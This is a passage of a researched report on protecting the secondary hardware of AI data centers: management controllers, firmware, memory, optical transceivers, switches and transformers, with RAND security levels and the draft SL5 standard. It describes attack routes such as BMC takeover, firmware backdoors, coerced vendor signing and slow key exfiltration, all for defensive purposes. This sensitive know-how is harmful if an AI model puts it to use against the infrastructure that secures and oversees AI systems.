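# Securing secondary AI hardware components and controlling physical proximity to data centers and research labs

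## What secondary components are and why they matter

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run AI models. Accelerators do most of the arithmetic. These are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Every other piece of hardware the site needs is a secondary component, from the memory and network parts inside the servers to the transformers and pumps outside them.

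Accelerators can't work without secondary components, which supply power, cooling and networking, and a few of these components can override the software of the server they sit in. Public debate about AI hardware still mostly concerns accelerators, partly because many secondary components are ordinary industrial goods. A person who gets close to a data center or research laboratory may also be able to pick up signals from the machines, reach equipment outside the walls, or do physical damage, so operators have to consider the components and their surroundings together.

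### From the grid connection to the accelerator

A single training job can run for several weeks, with thousands of accelerators adjusting the weights of one model. These weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Electricity for the job arrives from the grid at high voltage, and a transformer steps it down to a level the site's equipment can take. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes until generators start. Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, so pumps push coolant past the chips to carry the heat away. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers switch the power equipment and set the speed of the pumps.

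Inside the building, the power reaches the server boards, which hold the processors, the ordinary memory and the accelerators. Each board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets operators control the server remotely, even when its main system is off. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a BMC can change startup settings, control how the machine boots, and update firmware. Firmware is software that is stored in a hardware part and runs before and beneath the operating system. The BMC does all this over a management network separate from the one that carries the training data.

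High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory in the same package as the accelerator, which cannot run at full speed without it. During training, HBM holds the data, the weights and the gradients, which the job computes at each step to correct the weights.

Each accelerator in a training run works on its own share of the job, and the accelerators must combine their gradients before the next step can begin. Short links join the accelerators within a rack. For traffic between racks, a network card sends the data to an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light for the fiber. A switch directs the traffic to the right machine, where another transceiver turns the light back into electrical signals. This exchange happens at every step, so a fault in any of these parts can hold up accelerators that are working properly.

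At this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed server can halt a run of several weeks. They describe software that recomputes only the lost part of a step while the surviving machines keep working. Operators can therefore tolerate regular server failures, but no software can compensate for a failed power transformer.

### What there is to protect

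*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the most heavily defended AI systems. For a training site, that means keeping the weights and methods secret, making sure nobody has corrupted the training, and keeping the site running.

Weights and methods leak in different ways. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* (Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and a thief has trouble moving them unnoticed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, notes that a method can be small enough to leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

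Some arithmetic shows how much this matters for hardware. Suppose that a tampered part leaks 1,000 bits per second through some hidden channel:

- One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 250 years.
- A 20-kilobyte note on a training method would take 160 seconds.
- A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

A slow leak from a minor component is a poor way to steal a model directly, but it works well for stealing the secrets that protect the model. For example, a leaked encryption key may let an attacker decrypt a copy of the weights obtained by another route.

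Integrity is harder to monitor. Guo and Tomlinson discuss silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. Factory tests miss many such chips. These defects are accidental, but if a saboteur could produce the same symptom, engineers could easily mistake it for a defect, since they already expect some wrong results from hardware that nobody has tampered with.

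The most striking public claim about availability comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the security firm Gladstone AI. Gladstone's team visited a data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators, one of whom estimated that an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's security lead thought the facility, worth about $2 billion, would take at least six months and perhaps a year to recover. Outsiders cannot check the attack estimate because the published text redacts the component and the method. The recovery estimate deserves more confidence because it came from someone who knew the site, but it is still a single person's estimate and covers only that facility.

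### Spying, sabotage and scarcity

A component can matter because a spy can use it, because a saboteur can use it, or because the operator cannot replace it quickly. A BMC is useful to both spies and saboteurs. A transformer handles no data, but losing one can take a large part of a site offline. Gladstone found that many critical data center components were on back-order for several years. Such shortages make accidental losses, such as those from a fire, harder to recover from. They also make sabotage much more attractive, because an attacker gains more from damage that takes a year to repair than from damage that takes a day.

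Dependence on one country can combine all of these risks. IAPS treats Chinese-made components as both an ongoing route for tampering and a chokepoint, and recommends that governments map the dependence and then move the supply chains. In August 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission was preparing to ban imports of new Chinese-made optical transceivers, according to OECD's *Trump Administration Plans Ban on Chinese Data Center Components* (2026).

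Discussions of hardware supply chains often confuse two problems. The first is that incoming parts may have been altered at the factory or on the way. Interdiction means intercepting goods in transit to tamper with them before delivery. The second problem is diversion, the movement of goods away from their declared buyer, use or place. Diversion includes a supplier quietly giving a shipment to someone else and a smuggler carrying restricted hardware across a border.

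Tampering and diversion call for different evidence. A buyer who suspects tampering has the part and can X-ray it, test it or read its firmware. A buyer or government that suspects diversion has no part to examine and must work from invoices, customs data and serial numbers. Ruling out one problem does not rule out the other. The two can overlap in the resale market, where a diverted part may reach a later buyer without reliable provenance, meaning a documented history of who made, held and moved it.

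*America's Superintelligence Project* forecasts that China will divert generators, transformers and other parts to its own AI sites, and that American buyers will see longer waits for no clear reason. This is plausible, given that China announced a large AI investment program in January 2025. But it is nearly impossible to test from delivery dates alone because, as Gladstone concedes, buyers would blame the delays on rising demand or ordinary shipping trouble, and demand is rising. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, with data centers among the causes. To show diversion, someone would have to find the diverted transformers, or at least show that a supplier was filling Chinese orders first.

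### Ranking the components

No operator can examine everything with equal care. Five questions help to set priorities:

- Does unencrypted data pass through the part?
- Can the part control other parts?
- How few companies make it?
- How long does a replacement take?
- How hard is the part to inspect?

The table scores five components on these tests, from 1 (little concern) to 3 (serious concern). On the control test, 3 means the component can send commands to other components, and 2 means it can only stop them by failing. All the scores are the author's judgments.

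| Component | Unencrypted data | Control over other parts | Supplier concentration | Replacement time | Difficulty of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Optical transceiver | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| HBM | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Transformer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coolant pump | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The BMC scores 3 for control because it can rewrite its server's firmware. Gladstone estimates that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, supplies 70% of the world's BMCs. The BMC scores only 2 for unencrypted data because the weights do not normally pass through it, though an attacker who controls it may be able to move from there into the main system.

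HBM holds the weights in a form that the accelerator can use directly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Because HBM shares a package with the accelerator, operators cannot easily inspect or swap it, and they usually have to replace the whole accelerator when a stack fails.

The transceiver scores 3 on the assumption that traffic between machines is unencrypted. If the accelerators encrypt all data before sending it, as Thiergart and colleagues would require, the score drops to 1 and the transceiver becomes mostly a reliability problem. A technician can replace a single module in minutes, but a market-wide shortage would be harder to resolve.

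The transformer's score for supplier concentration is the least certain in the table. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* quotes a 2021 assessment by the US National Intelligence Council that China is the leading supplier of advanced grid components. But that assessment concerned ultrahigh-voltage systems, which run well above the voltages data centers normally connect at, so it is weak evidence about the transformer at a typical site. The pump scores low mainly because sites can keep spares and technicians can take a pump apart.

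Row totals are a poor way to rank the parts, because the five tests measure how much harm a part could do, not how likely an attacker is to succeed. HBM would have the highest total, 13, and the BMC would be second with 12, but the BMC probably deserves attention sooner. Tampering with HBM requires getting inside a memory maker or a packaging plant, while attacking a BMC may only require finding a flaw in firmware that an honest manufacturer shipped years ago. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated hardware supply-chain attacks as much harder than software ones for the two weakest classes of attacker. Totals can also hide a single 3 that is decisive on its own. For example, a transformer's replacement time matters even if nobody can steal data through it.

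### RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard

Which of these risks an operator should worry about depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, provides the usual terms for describing attackers. It sorts attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources and defines a security level to match each.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
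|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state groups, standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders in the SL3 row have less money and expertise than the figures suggest, but they already have access. The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the attacks in question, while a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

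At SL3, RAND already expects an organization to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including secondary components such as air conditioners. But the 2024 report covered only the theft of weights, not sabotage or outages, so the levels as first written offer little guidance on protecting a power transformer. Its experts also disagreed most about the strongest attackers, and gave widely varying answers on supply-chain attacks and physical intrusion. Those cases matter most for secondary components, so the upper rows of the table are only rough guides to the scale of an operation.

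*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, then proposed a national program to reach the top level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is working to turn that level into a standard. In March 2026 it published version 0.1, a preliminary and nonbinding draft by Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a contributor listed only as Guy. The acknowledgments include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that this does not imply endorsement.

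It assumes RAND's top class of attacker, a state-backed operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Unlike the 2024 report, it covers sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company close to fully automating its own research. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal the company's models or stop its work.

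The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and buying hardware. A company cannot add a security feature to a chip after its design has gone to the factory, and it cannot easily rebuild a finished data hall. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sounds more optimistic, offering a design for SL5 facilities that builders could start on today using proven technologies. The two differ less than they seem to, because RAND's design is for inference, meaning running already trained models, with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. A company that is training new models and changing its code every day could not easily work under those constraints.

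The SL5 draft covers secondary components less thoroughly than its ambitions suggest. It has detailed rules for network encryptors, shielding and secure zones. But of the nine controls in its supply-chain chapter, six mostly refer the reader to existing NIST guidance (SP 800-161), and the other three concern accelerators. One of the six calls for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of critical hardware, but doesn't specify which hardware is critical. The draft details acceptance tests only for accelerators.

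NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for comment until September 25, 2026, covers the computing environment but leaves power, cooling, the building and the wider supply chain to separate work. Neither document gives operators a specific acceptance test for a transceiver or a transformer.

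## Management controllers and server firmware

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts, separate from those of the server it manages. Operators depend on it because a large site has too many servers for technicians to visit each one that crashes. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented the fullest recent survey of BMC weaknesses, *Lights Out* (2026), at the Black Hat conference in August.

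### What a BMC can do

Suppose that a server stops responding in the middle of the night. A technician at home can log in to its BMC and:

1. read the temperature, voltage and fan sensors to look for a cause;
2. switch the server off and on again;
3. attach a disk image over the network, which the server treats as a USB drive;
4. start the server from that image and reinstall the operating system, using a remote screen and keyboard;
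5. replace firmware, including the boot firmware (UEFI), which starts the main processor and loads the operating system.

An intruder with the same login can do all of this too. They can bypass every password on the installed operating system by starting the server from their own disk image, although encryption can still protect the data on the disks.

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove an intruder from the BMC. The installer writes only to the server's disks, while the BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on a separate flash chip. The BMC also draws standby power whenever the server is plugged in, so it starts before the server does and keeps running after a shutdown. Updating the BMC's firmware may not remove the intruder either, because the BMC usually carries out the update itself. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in 2021 in controllers made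 by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The implant simulated firmware upgrades without installing them and could wipe the server's disks on command.

Some BMCs can also read the server's memory directly. In 2019, researchers used an HPE controller to recover encryption keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. The controller could read only 16 megabytes of memory at a time, but that is more than enough for keys. Many servers, however, have a hardware filter that limits which memory an attached device can reach, and Moore found that getting from the BMC into the server's memory was the hardest step of an attack.

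### From one BMC to thousands

The BMCs at a site usually share a management network, and many of them run the same firmware. An intruder might reach this network through an administrator's laptop or through a single server. On some common models, anyone with full control of the server can create an account on its BMC without knowing a BMC password. Once on the network, the intruder can use one unpatched flaw to break into every controller of the same type that they can contact.

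*A Historic First*, from the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a possible attack that makes thousands of servers restart repeatedly, which the operator can stop only by going to the machines. No one has reported such an attack on an AI data center, but recovery would be slow. If each server took a technician 15 minutes, 20 technicians would need 125 hours each to restore 10,000 servers. Eclypsium adds that an attacker could destroy some hardware by raising its voltage.

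Companies that rent out AI servers have a harder version of this problem, because their customers may be the intruders. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 25 of these companies over about four months. The faults they found included BMC networks that customers could reach and servers passed to new customers without a fresh installation. Even a fresh installation may not be enough, because some network cards contain their own computer, and Nanos and colleagues point out that its software also survives a wipe of the server.

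### Who makes the chips and the firmware

ASPEED designs most BMC chips. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, every Nvidia DGX server contains ASPEED chips, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems have them in modular form. Gladstone calls BMCs a "soft underbelly" of AI server security. It expects that China already targets ASPEED, but its published text gives no evidence that anyone has broken into the company. Gladstone also warns that ASPEED has begun to use processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, and that outsiders have barely examined these cores.

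Gladstone wants a simple American-made replacement that outsiders can audit, with government purchase guarantees to create demand. Until then, it would require suppliers to disclose where their BMC chips come from. A second source would reduce the damage from tampering at ASPEED or from a supply cutoff. It would do much less about the weaknesses researchers have documented, which are mostly in firmware. The main exception, made public in January 2019, is that two generations of ASPEED chips shipped with internal connections that let the server read and change all of the BMC's memory. Firmware can switch these connections off, but Moore says affected parts kept shipping for years.

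The firmware market looks more diverse. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Cisco each have their own firmware, and the American company AMI sells its MegaRAC firmware to other manufacturers, some of which rebrand it. The largest cloud companies use OpenBMC, a free, open-source alternative, and Moore lists Supermicro, Dell and Nvidia among the companies whose products build on it. He collected firmware from 40 vendors. There seems to be no public estimate of the vendors' market shares.

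Counting vendors overstates the diversity of firmware, however, because vendors borrow code from one another and from the same open-source projects. Slashdot's *Hackable Intel and Lenovo Hardware That Went Undetected For 5 Years* describes how a flaw in one open-source package affected servers from Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, some of which will never be patched.

Vendors also follow the same standard, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which dates from 2004 and is the usual protocol for controlling servers remotely. It requires a BMC to send out a value computed from the password before the person logging in has proved their identity. An attacker can copy this value and test guesses against it elsewhere without alerting anyone. Moore found 24,129 BMCs on the public internet that send out this value, and SANS, a security training organization, reports a similar count from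 the company Lava Security. Vendors can't fully fix the problem while they follow the standard.

### Documented flaws

The table lists major flaws disclosed since the start of 2025. Severity scores run from 0 to 10 and come from Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, The Hacker News (2025), BeyondMachines' *Critical Cisco IMC Authentication Bypass Allows Remote Administrative Takeover* and Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026).

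| Disclosed | Product | What an attacker gains | Severity | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AMI MegaRAC | Full control of the BMC without a password | 10.0 | Confirmed |
| September 2025 | Supermicro BMCs (two flaws) | A way to install altered firmware | 6.6 and 6.4 | None known for the first |
| April 2026 | Cisco server controllers | The power to change any user's password | 9.8 | None by early April |
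| October 2026 | Boot firmware used by most server vendors | A way to run code in the boot firmware | 9.5 | Exploit in circulation |

Eclypsium discovered the MegaRAC flaw (CVE-2024-54085). On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025). It was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA named no attackers or victims in its notice, so it is unclear how widely attackers used the flaw or whether they used it against AI companies. Moore traces criminals' use of BMCs back to at least 2018, when the JungleSec ransomware got into servers through them.

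The moderate scores for Supermicro are somewhat misleading. They presumably reflect that an attacker must first become an administrator of the BMC or, as Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* notes of a later variant, trick an administrator into installing the file. But an attacker who has already logged in through another flaw could use one of these to keep access permanently. CISA rates the technical impact of the 6.6 flaw as "total" and records no exploitation (GCVE, 2025).

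Cisco fixed its flaw together with nine others, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026). CyberMaterial reported no sign of exploitation and no workaround for customers who could not install the update. The boot firmware flaw from October is the most recent and potentially the broadest. Harper (2026) writes in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that an exploit is circulating, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed attack.

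Moore's survey suggests that these cases are a small part of the problem. He confirmed 123 findings in products from 31 vendors and rated 9 of them critical. Most require a valid login, but a few do not. Once he included his own discoveries, the share of management devices that an attacker could take over without a password rose from 2% to 23% among about 125,000 on the public internet, and from 8% to 29% among about 130,000 inside corporate networks.

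More than a fifth of the internet addresses were decoys set up to attract attackers. Excluding them would raise the internet figure to about 29% as well, so by this measure the devices inside companies were no safer than the exposed ones. Neither group is a sample of AI data centers, whose operators may do better or worse.

### The disputed Supermicro implant

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacturing, and that the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and other American companies. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper by the University of Cambridge's security group, explains that the alleged chip was attached to the baseboard management controller (BMC). A BMC can install a server's operating system, so a chip that interfered with the BMC could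 also interfere with how the server starts.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their statements. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in February 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Bloomberg has never produced an altered board for outsiders to examine.

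The best evidence since then supports a different claim, that someone who rents a server can leave a backdoor in its firmware for the next customer. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* describes a 2019 experiment in which Eclypsium rented a Supermicro server from IBM's cloud, planted a backdoor in its BMC firmware, and returned it for reuse. IBM did not detect or remove the change. In Ars Technica's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server*, Moore called it "ridiculously dangerous" to rent a whole server with its BMC enabled, because an earlier customer may have tampered with it.

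The experiment confirms that Supermicro's BMCs were easy to subvert, but not that anyone in a factory did so. If anything, it makes Bloomberg's 2018 story a little less likely, because an attacker who can quietly change firmware has less need for an extra chip that someone may find under a microscope. But a chip would survive if the buyer rewrote all the firmware on delivery, so physically inspecting incoming boards is worth some effort even if the story was wrong.

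### Defenses and their limits

The cheapest protection is a separate management network that only a few administrators can reach, and runZero recommends it for any BMC that still lacks a fix. But operators can wrongly believe they have one, because on many boards the BMC can share the server's ordinary network port, and on some products an administrator's command switches it to that port. A separate network also doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the BMC through the server itself. Moore notes that some cloud companies turn off the internal channel that makes this possible. Blocking BMCs from contacting each other, which they rarely need to do, would also help.

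Firmware signing is meant to keep out altered updates. The vendor computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs that fingerprint with a private key. Before installing the file, the BMC recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. This works only if the BMC checks everything it will later run. In Supermicro's design, a table inside the update file listed the parts the signature covered, and researchers at the security company Binarly found they could replace it with their own.

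*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recounts how Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes and more than a year to solve this problem. Ivanov considers the January 2026 versions sound, but he has reservations because Supermicro did not replace its signing keys and, on one model, put the new check where an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass it.

A hardware root of trust is a component that nobody can alter after manufacture. It checks the first piece of firmware before that piece runs, that piece checks the next, and so on until the operating system starts. Guo and Tomlinson recommend it against attacks on boot firmware. However, one of Binarly's bypasses worked whether or not Supermicro's root of trust was switched on, because the mistake was in a later check. A root of trust also checks firmware at startup, so it can miss an attacker who breaks into firmware that is already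 running, and a BMC may run for months without a restart.

Attestation lets the operator check a device's firmware remotely. The operator's server sends the device a random number, and the device returns it with fingerprints of its firmware, all signed with a key built into the hardware. The operator then compares the fingerprints with an approved list. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The hardware key matters because without it, as iLOBleed shows, the operator has to rely on what the installed firmware reports about itself.

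Attestation can confirm that a device runs a known firmware version, but not that the version is safe. A BMC with the vulnerable release of MegaRAC would have passed until someone removed that release from the approved list. An attacker with physical access may also be able to extract the attestation keys, which is mainly a concern in shared buildings.

Open firmware lets outsiders look for flaws before attackers do. Moore thinks the industry is probably heading toward OpenBMC. OpenBMC's record so far is mixed. Google found a flaw with the maximum severity score in 2021, and the runZero post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed further critical flaws in September. Part of the difficulty is the amount of code. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counts 8.9 million lines of C in one BMC's software, more than in a standard build of the Linux kernel.

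AI is making this kind of review much cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. Moore's project used 38 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, in a single month. In one test, he gave eight models the same HPE firmware, which had twelve known issues. All eight found the same six issues, but two others were each found by only one model. A buyer who relies on a single model's review should therefore expect it to miss some issues. AI review does not require open-source firmware, since Moore worked largely from firmware that vendors had published only in compiled form.

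### When the vendor is coerced

A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's private key approved the firmware, but not whether the vendor approved it willingly. If a government orders a company to sign an altered version, every BMC will accept the update, the root of trust will let it run, and attestation will report a fingerprint that matches the vendor's list. Someone who steals the key can also get the altered update past the signature check.

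Operators can make this harder by requiring their own signature on firmware as well as the vendor's, or by comparing fingerprints with other customers to check that nobody has sent them a special version. With open firmware, they can also build the software from the published code and check that the result matches what the vendor shipped. The largest cloud companies could do all of this themselves, while a smaller AI company would probably have to share the work with others.

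These measures are good at catching an altered version that goes to one customer. They would be much less effective if the vendor put a deliberate weakness into the version that everyone gets. A careful saboteur would make the weakness look like an ordinary programming mistake, and Moore's survey suggests that such mistakes are common. Reviewers might still find it, but they would have trouble proving that it was deliberate.

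## Optical transceivers and network equipment

A fast electrical signal fades after a few meters of copper cable, so most links between racks in an AI data center run over glass fiber. Each end of a fiber needs an optical transceiver, a module roughly the size of a pack of chewing gum that slides into a port on a switch or network card.

### Inside a transceiver

In a common type of module, which carries 800 gigabits per second, data takes the following path:

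1. The switch or network card (the host) sends the data into the module over eight electrical lanes.
2. A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the signal, which loses its shape on the way across the circuit board.
3. A laser supplies steady light, and a modulator varies its brightness between four levels. Each level stands for two bits.
4. At the other end of the fiber, a light sensor turns the brightness back into an electrical signal, and a second DSP recovers the bits.

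A small controller in the module sets the laser's power and monitors its temperature. The host queries the controller over a slow management link, separate from the data lanes, and can usually replace the controller's firmware over the same link.

The DSP handles the data, while the controller can switch the laser off. In a Chinese module, these two chips often have different origins. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* notes that the DSPs come mostly from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom. The module maker typically supplies the controller's firmware and installs the DSP's. It would therefore be easier for a Chinese manufacturer to sabotage its modules than to read the traffic.

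### Why a site needs so many

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, each with one network port, and three layers of switches. To avoid congestion, each layer needs about as many links as there are accelerators, for a total of 300,000. Each link has a transceiver at both ends, so the site needs 600,000 transceivers. Copper cables can replace the links nearest the accelerators, which would reduce the total to 400,000. Some sites need millions of transceivers, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). Bulk orders can be a clue to an unannounced cluster.

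If 1% of optical transceivers fail each year, a site with 600,000 replaces about 16 a day. A saboteur could easily hide a few extra failures among these, but not the loss of thousands of transceivers in the same minute.

### What a malicious transceiver could do

There seems to be no public case of a tampered transceiver in a data center. Analysts consulted for *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) called the concern valid but hypothetical. Some of the possible attacks are much harder than others.

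| Attack | What it requires | Public evidence | Does link encryption help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail on command | Altered controller firmware and a trigger | Research on other devices | Slightly |
| Degrade the link | Altered controller firmware | Common by accident, conjecture as an attack | No |
| Attack the host | Altered firmware and a flaw in the host's software | Conjecture | No |
| Copy traffic | An altered DSP or extra chip, and a way to get the data out | Research on slow copper links | Yes |

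Altered firmware could make a transceiver fail on command, because the transceiver's controller can already switch off the laser for maintenance. The closest research concerns lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses and, like transceivers, combine a laser with signal processing and updatable firmware. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware that stays dormant in a lidar sensor until a particular light signal arrives. Tests of normal performance would miss such malware, and a single altered firmware image could end up in a whole production run.

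The difficult part is triggering the failure, because a transceiver usually has no calendar clock. Its controller could count hours of operation, but then modules installed on different days would fail on different days. To disable a whole site at once, the attacker would have to send the modules a signal, either in the traffic or through the management link. Encryption makes it harder to hide a message in the traffic, but a pattern of bursts and pauses would still get through.

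The FCC order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) cites AcidRain, malware that wiped satellite modems across Europe in 2022, as an example of what compromised hardware can do. But the attackers reached those modems through the operator's management network, so the case is better evidence for protecting management networks than for avoiding foreign parts.

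**Degrading a link.** Fast optical links always produce some errors, which the equipment corrects up to a limit. A module that slightly weakened its laser could occasionally push a link past that limit, forcing the machines to resend data. One slow link can hold up the whole training run. If it adds 50 milliseconds to a step that normally takes one second, a job on 100,000 accelerators loses almost 5% of its output, equivalent to about 4,800 idle accelerators.

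Technicians would probably first blame errors from an altered transceiver on a dirty connector. The transceiver's controller could also misreport the strength of its laser, but the host counts corrected errors independently. Operators who compare those counts across suppliers and production batches would have a fair chance of noticing a pattern.

**Attacking the host.** Over the management link, a transceiver only responds to the host's requests for data and has no direct access to the host's memory. To take over the host, it would have to exploit a flaw in the software that reads its responses. Such flaws are plausible because researchers have found many in BMC firmware, but no one seems to have publicly demonstrated this attack with a data center transceiver. A module has enough space for the hardware this attack would need, since some fiber modules for home internet service contain a complete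 Linux computer.

**Copying traffic.** All the data on the link passes through the module, but the module can store almost none of it. An 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes per second, so one megabyte of spare memory would hold 10 microseconds of traffic. The management link carries around a million bits per second at best, and only when the host reads data from the module. Sending a terabyte of weights at that speed would take three months. An encryption key would again be a better target, if the module could identify it in the passing traffic.

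*Reflecthernet* (2026) demonstrates an implant hidden in a copper Ethernet cable that changes how the cable reflects radio waves. Someone nearby directs a radio beam at the cable and recovers the traffic in one direction from the reflection. The target is a 100-megabit link, which is 8,000 times slower than an 800-gigabit one. A spy who can get into the building can tap fiber more simply with a passive splitter, which diverts some of the light. Network operators use these splitters for monitoring.

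### Switches are a better target

A compromised switch can do much more harm than a compromised transceiver. It has its own operating system and administrator accounts, and often a BMC. It reads the destination of every packet, so it can select the traffic an attacker wants and send it elsewhere. Most switches also have a standard feature called port mirroring, which copies traffic so that administrators can diagnose faults. In August 2025, the US and allied governments warned that Chinese state hackers were using this kind of feature on telecommunications companies' routers.

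These hackers mostly got in through known software flaws, without tampering with any hardware. An attacker with a choice would therefore probably start with a switch. A failed switch also does more damage, because a 64-port switch takes down 64 links.

### What encryption hides

Encryption is the main defense against copied traffic, but its protection depends on where data is encrypted and decrypted. Encryption inside the transceiver would be useless against a malicious transceiver. If switches encrypt each link, the transceivers carry only encrypted data, but every switch along the way decrypts the data and can read it. If the accelerator or its network card encrypts the data and only the receiving machine decrypts it, neither the transceivers nor the switches can read it.

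Encryption uses little bandwidth. MACsec, the usual standard for Ethernet links, adds up to 32 bytes to each packet, or less than 1% of a 4,096-byte packet. A harder problem is that some Nvidia switches speed up training by adding gradients together as they pass through. The switches must read the gradients to add them, so an operator who wants the speedup has to trust the switches with the data.

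Authenticated encryption stops a malicious component from reading data or altering it unnoticed, but it doesn't hide the timing or volume of traffic. Training traffic comes in bursts, one or more per step, so anyone who can see the bursts can work out how long a step takes.

The volume of network traffic can reveal something about a model's size. In ring all-reduce, a common method of combining gradients, each accelerator sends almost twice the size of its gradients at every step. At two bytes per gradient, that is about four bytes per weight, so an accelerator that sends 40 gigabytes per step is working on about 10 billion weights. For large models this is only a lower bound, because each accelerator holds just part of the model. The number would be easy to leak because it is only a few bytes long.

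Encryption does nothing to prevent outages. A transceiver that can't read a single bit can still turn off its laser.

### Which accelerator links have encryption today

In Nvidia's current racks, accelerators exchange data over NVLink, which runs over copper and so doesn't pass through transceivers. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, and Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin racks protect data across all their processors and accelerators.

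Protection between racks, where the transceivers are, is less consistent. Recent Nvidia network cards can encrypt Ethernet traffic, but the operator has to turn this on. The standard for InfiniBand, the other common network for training, includes keys that control access but no data encryption. Ultra Ethernet, a 2025 standard for AI networks, makes encryption optional. Google published its PSP protocol in 2022 and uses it to encrypt traffic between machines in its data centers. It is unclear whether the direct links between TPUs have similar protection.

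AI companies rarely disclose whether they encrypt their training networks. An operator should assume that its transceivers and switches can read the traffic until it has confirmed that encryption is on. The encryption rule in the draft SL5 standard would remove this uncertainty.

### Who makes the transceivers

Estimates of the Chinese share of the market range from about half to more than 70%, mostly because they measure different things. Two of the figures come from the research firm Counterpoint and appear in a Korean news report, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026). Another comes from Cignal AI (2026), a research firm specializing in optical equipment. The least clear figure is the 56% in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026), described as market share in the headline and as manufacturing capacity in the summary.

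| What the figure measures | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Units shipped in 2025, all optical transceivers | About two thirds | Counterpoint, in 권 |
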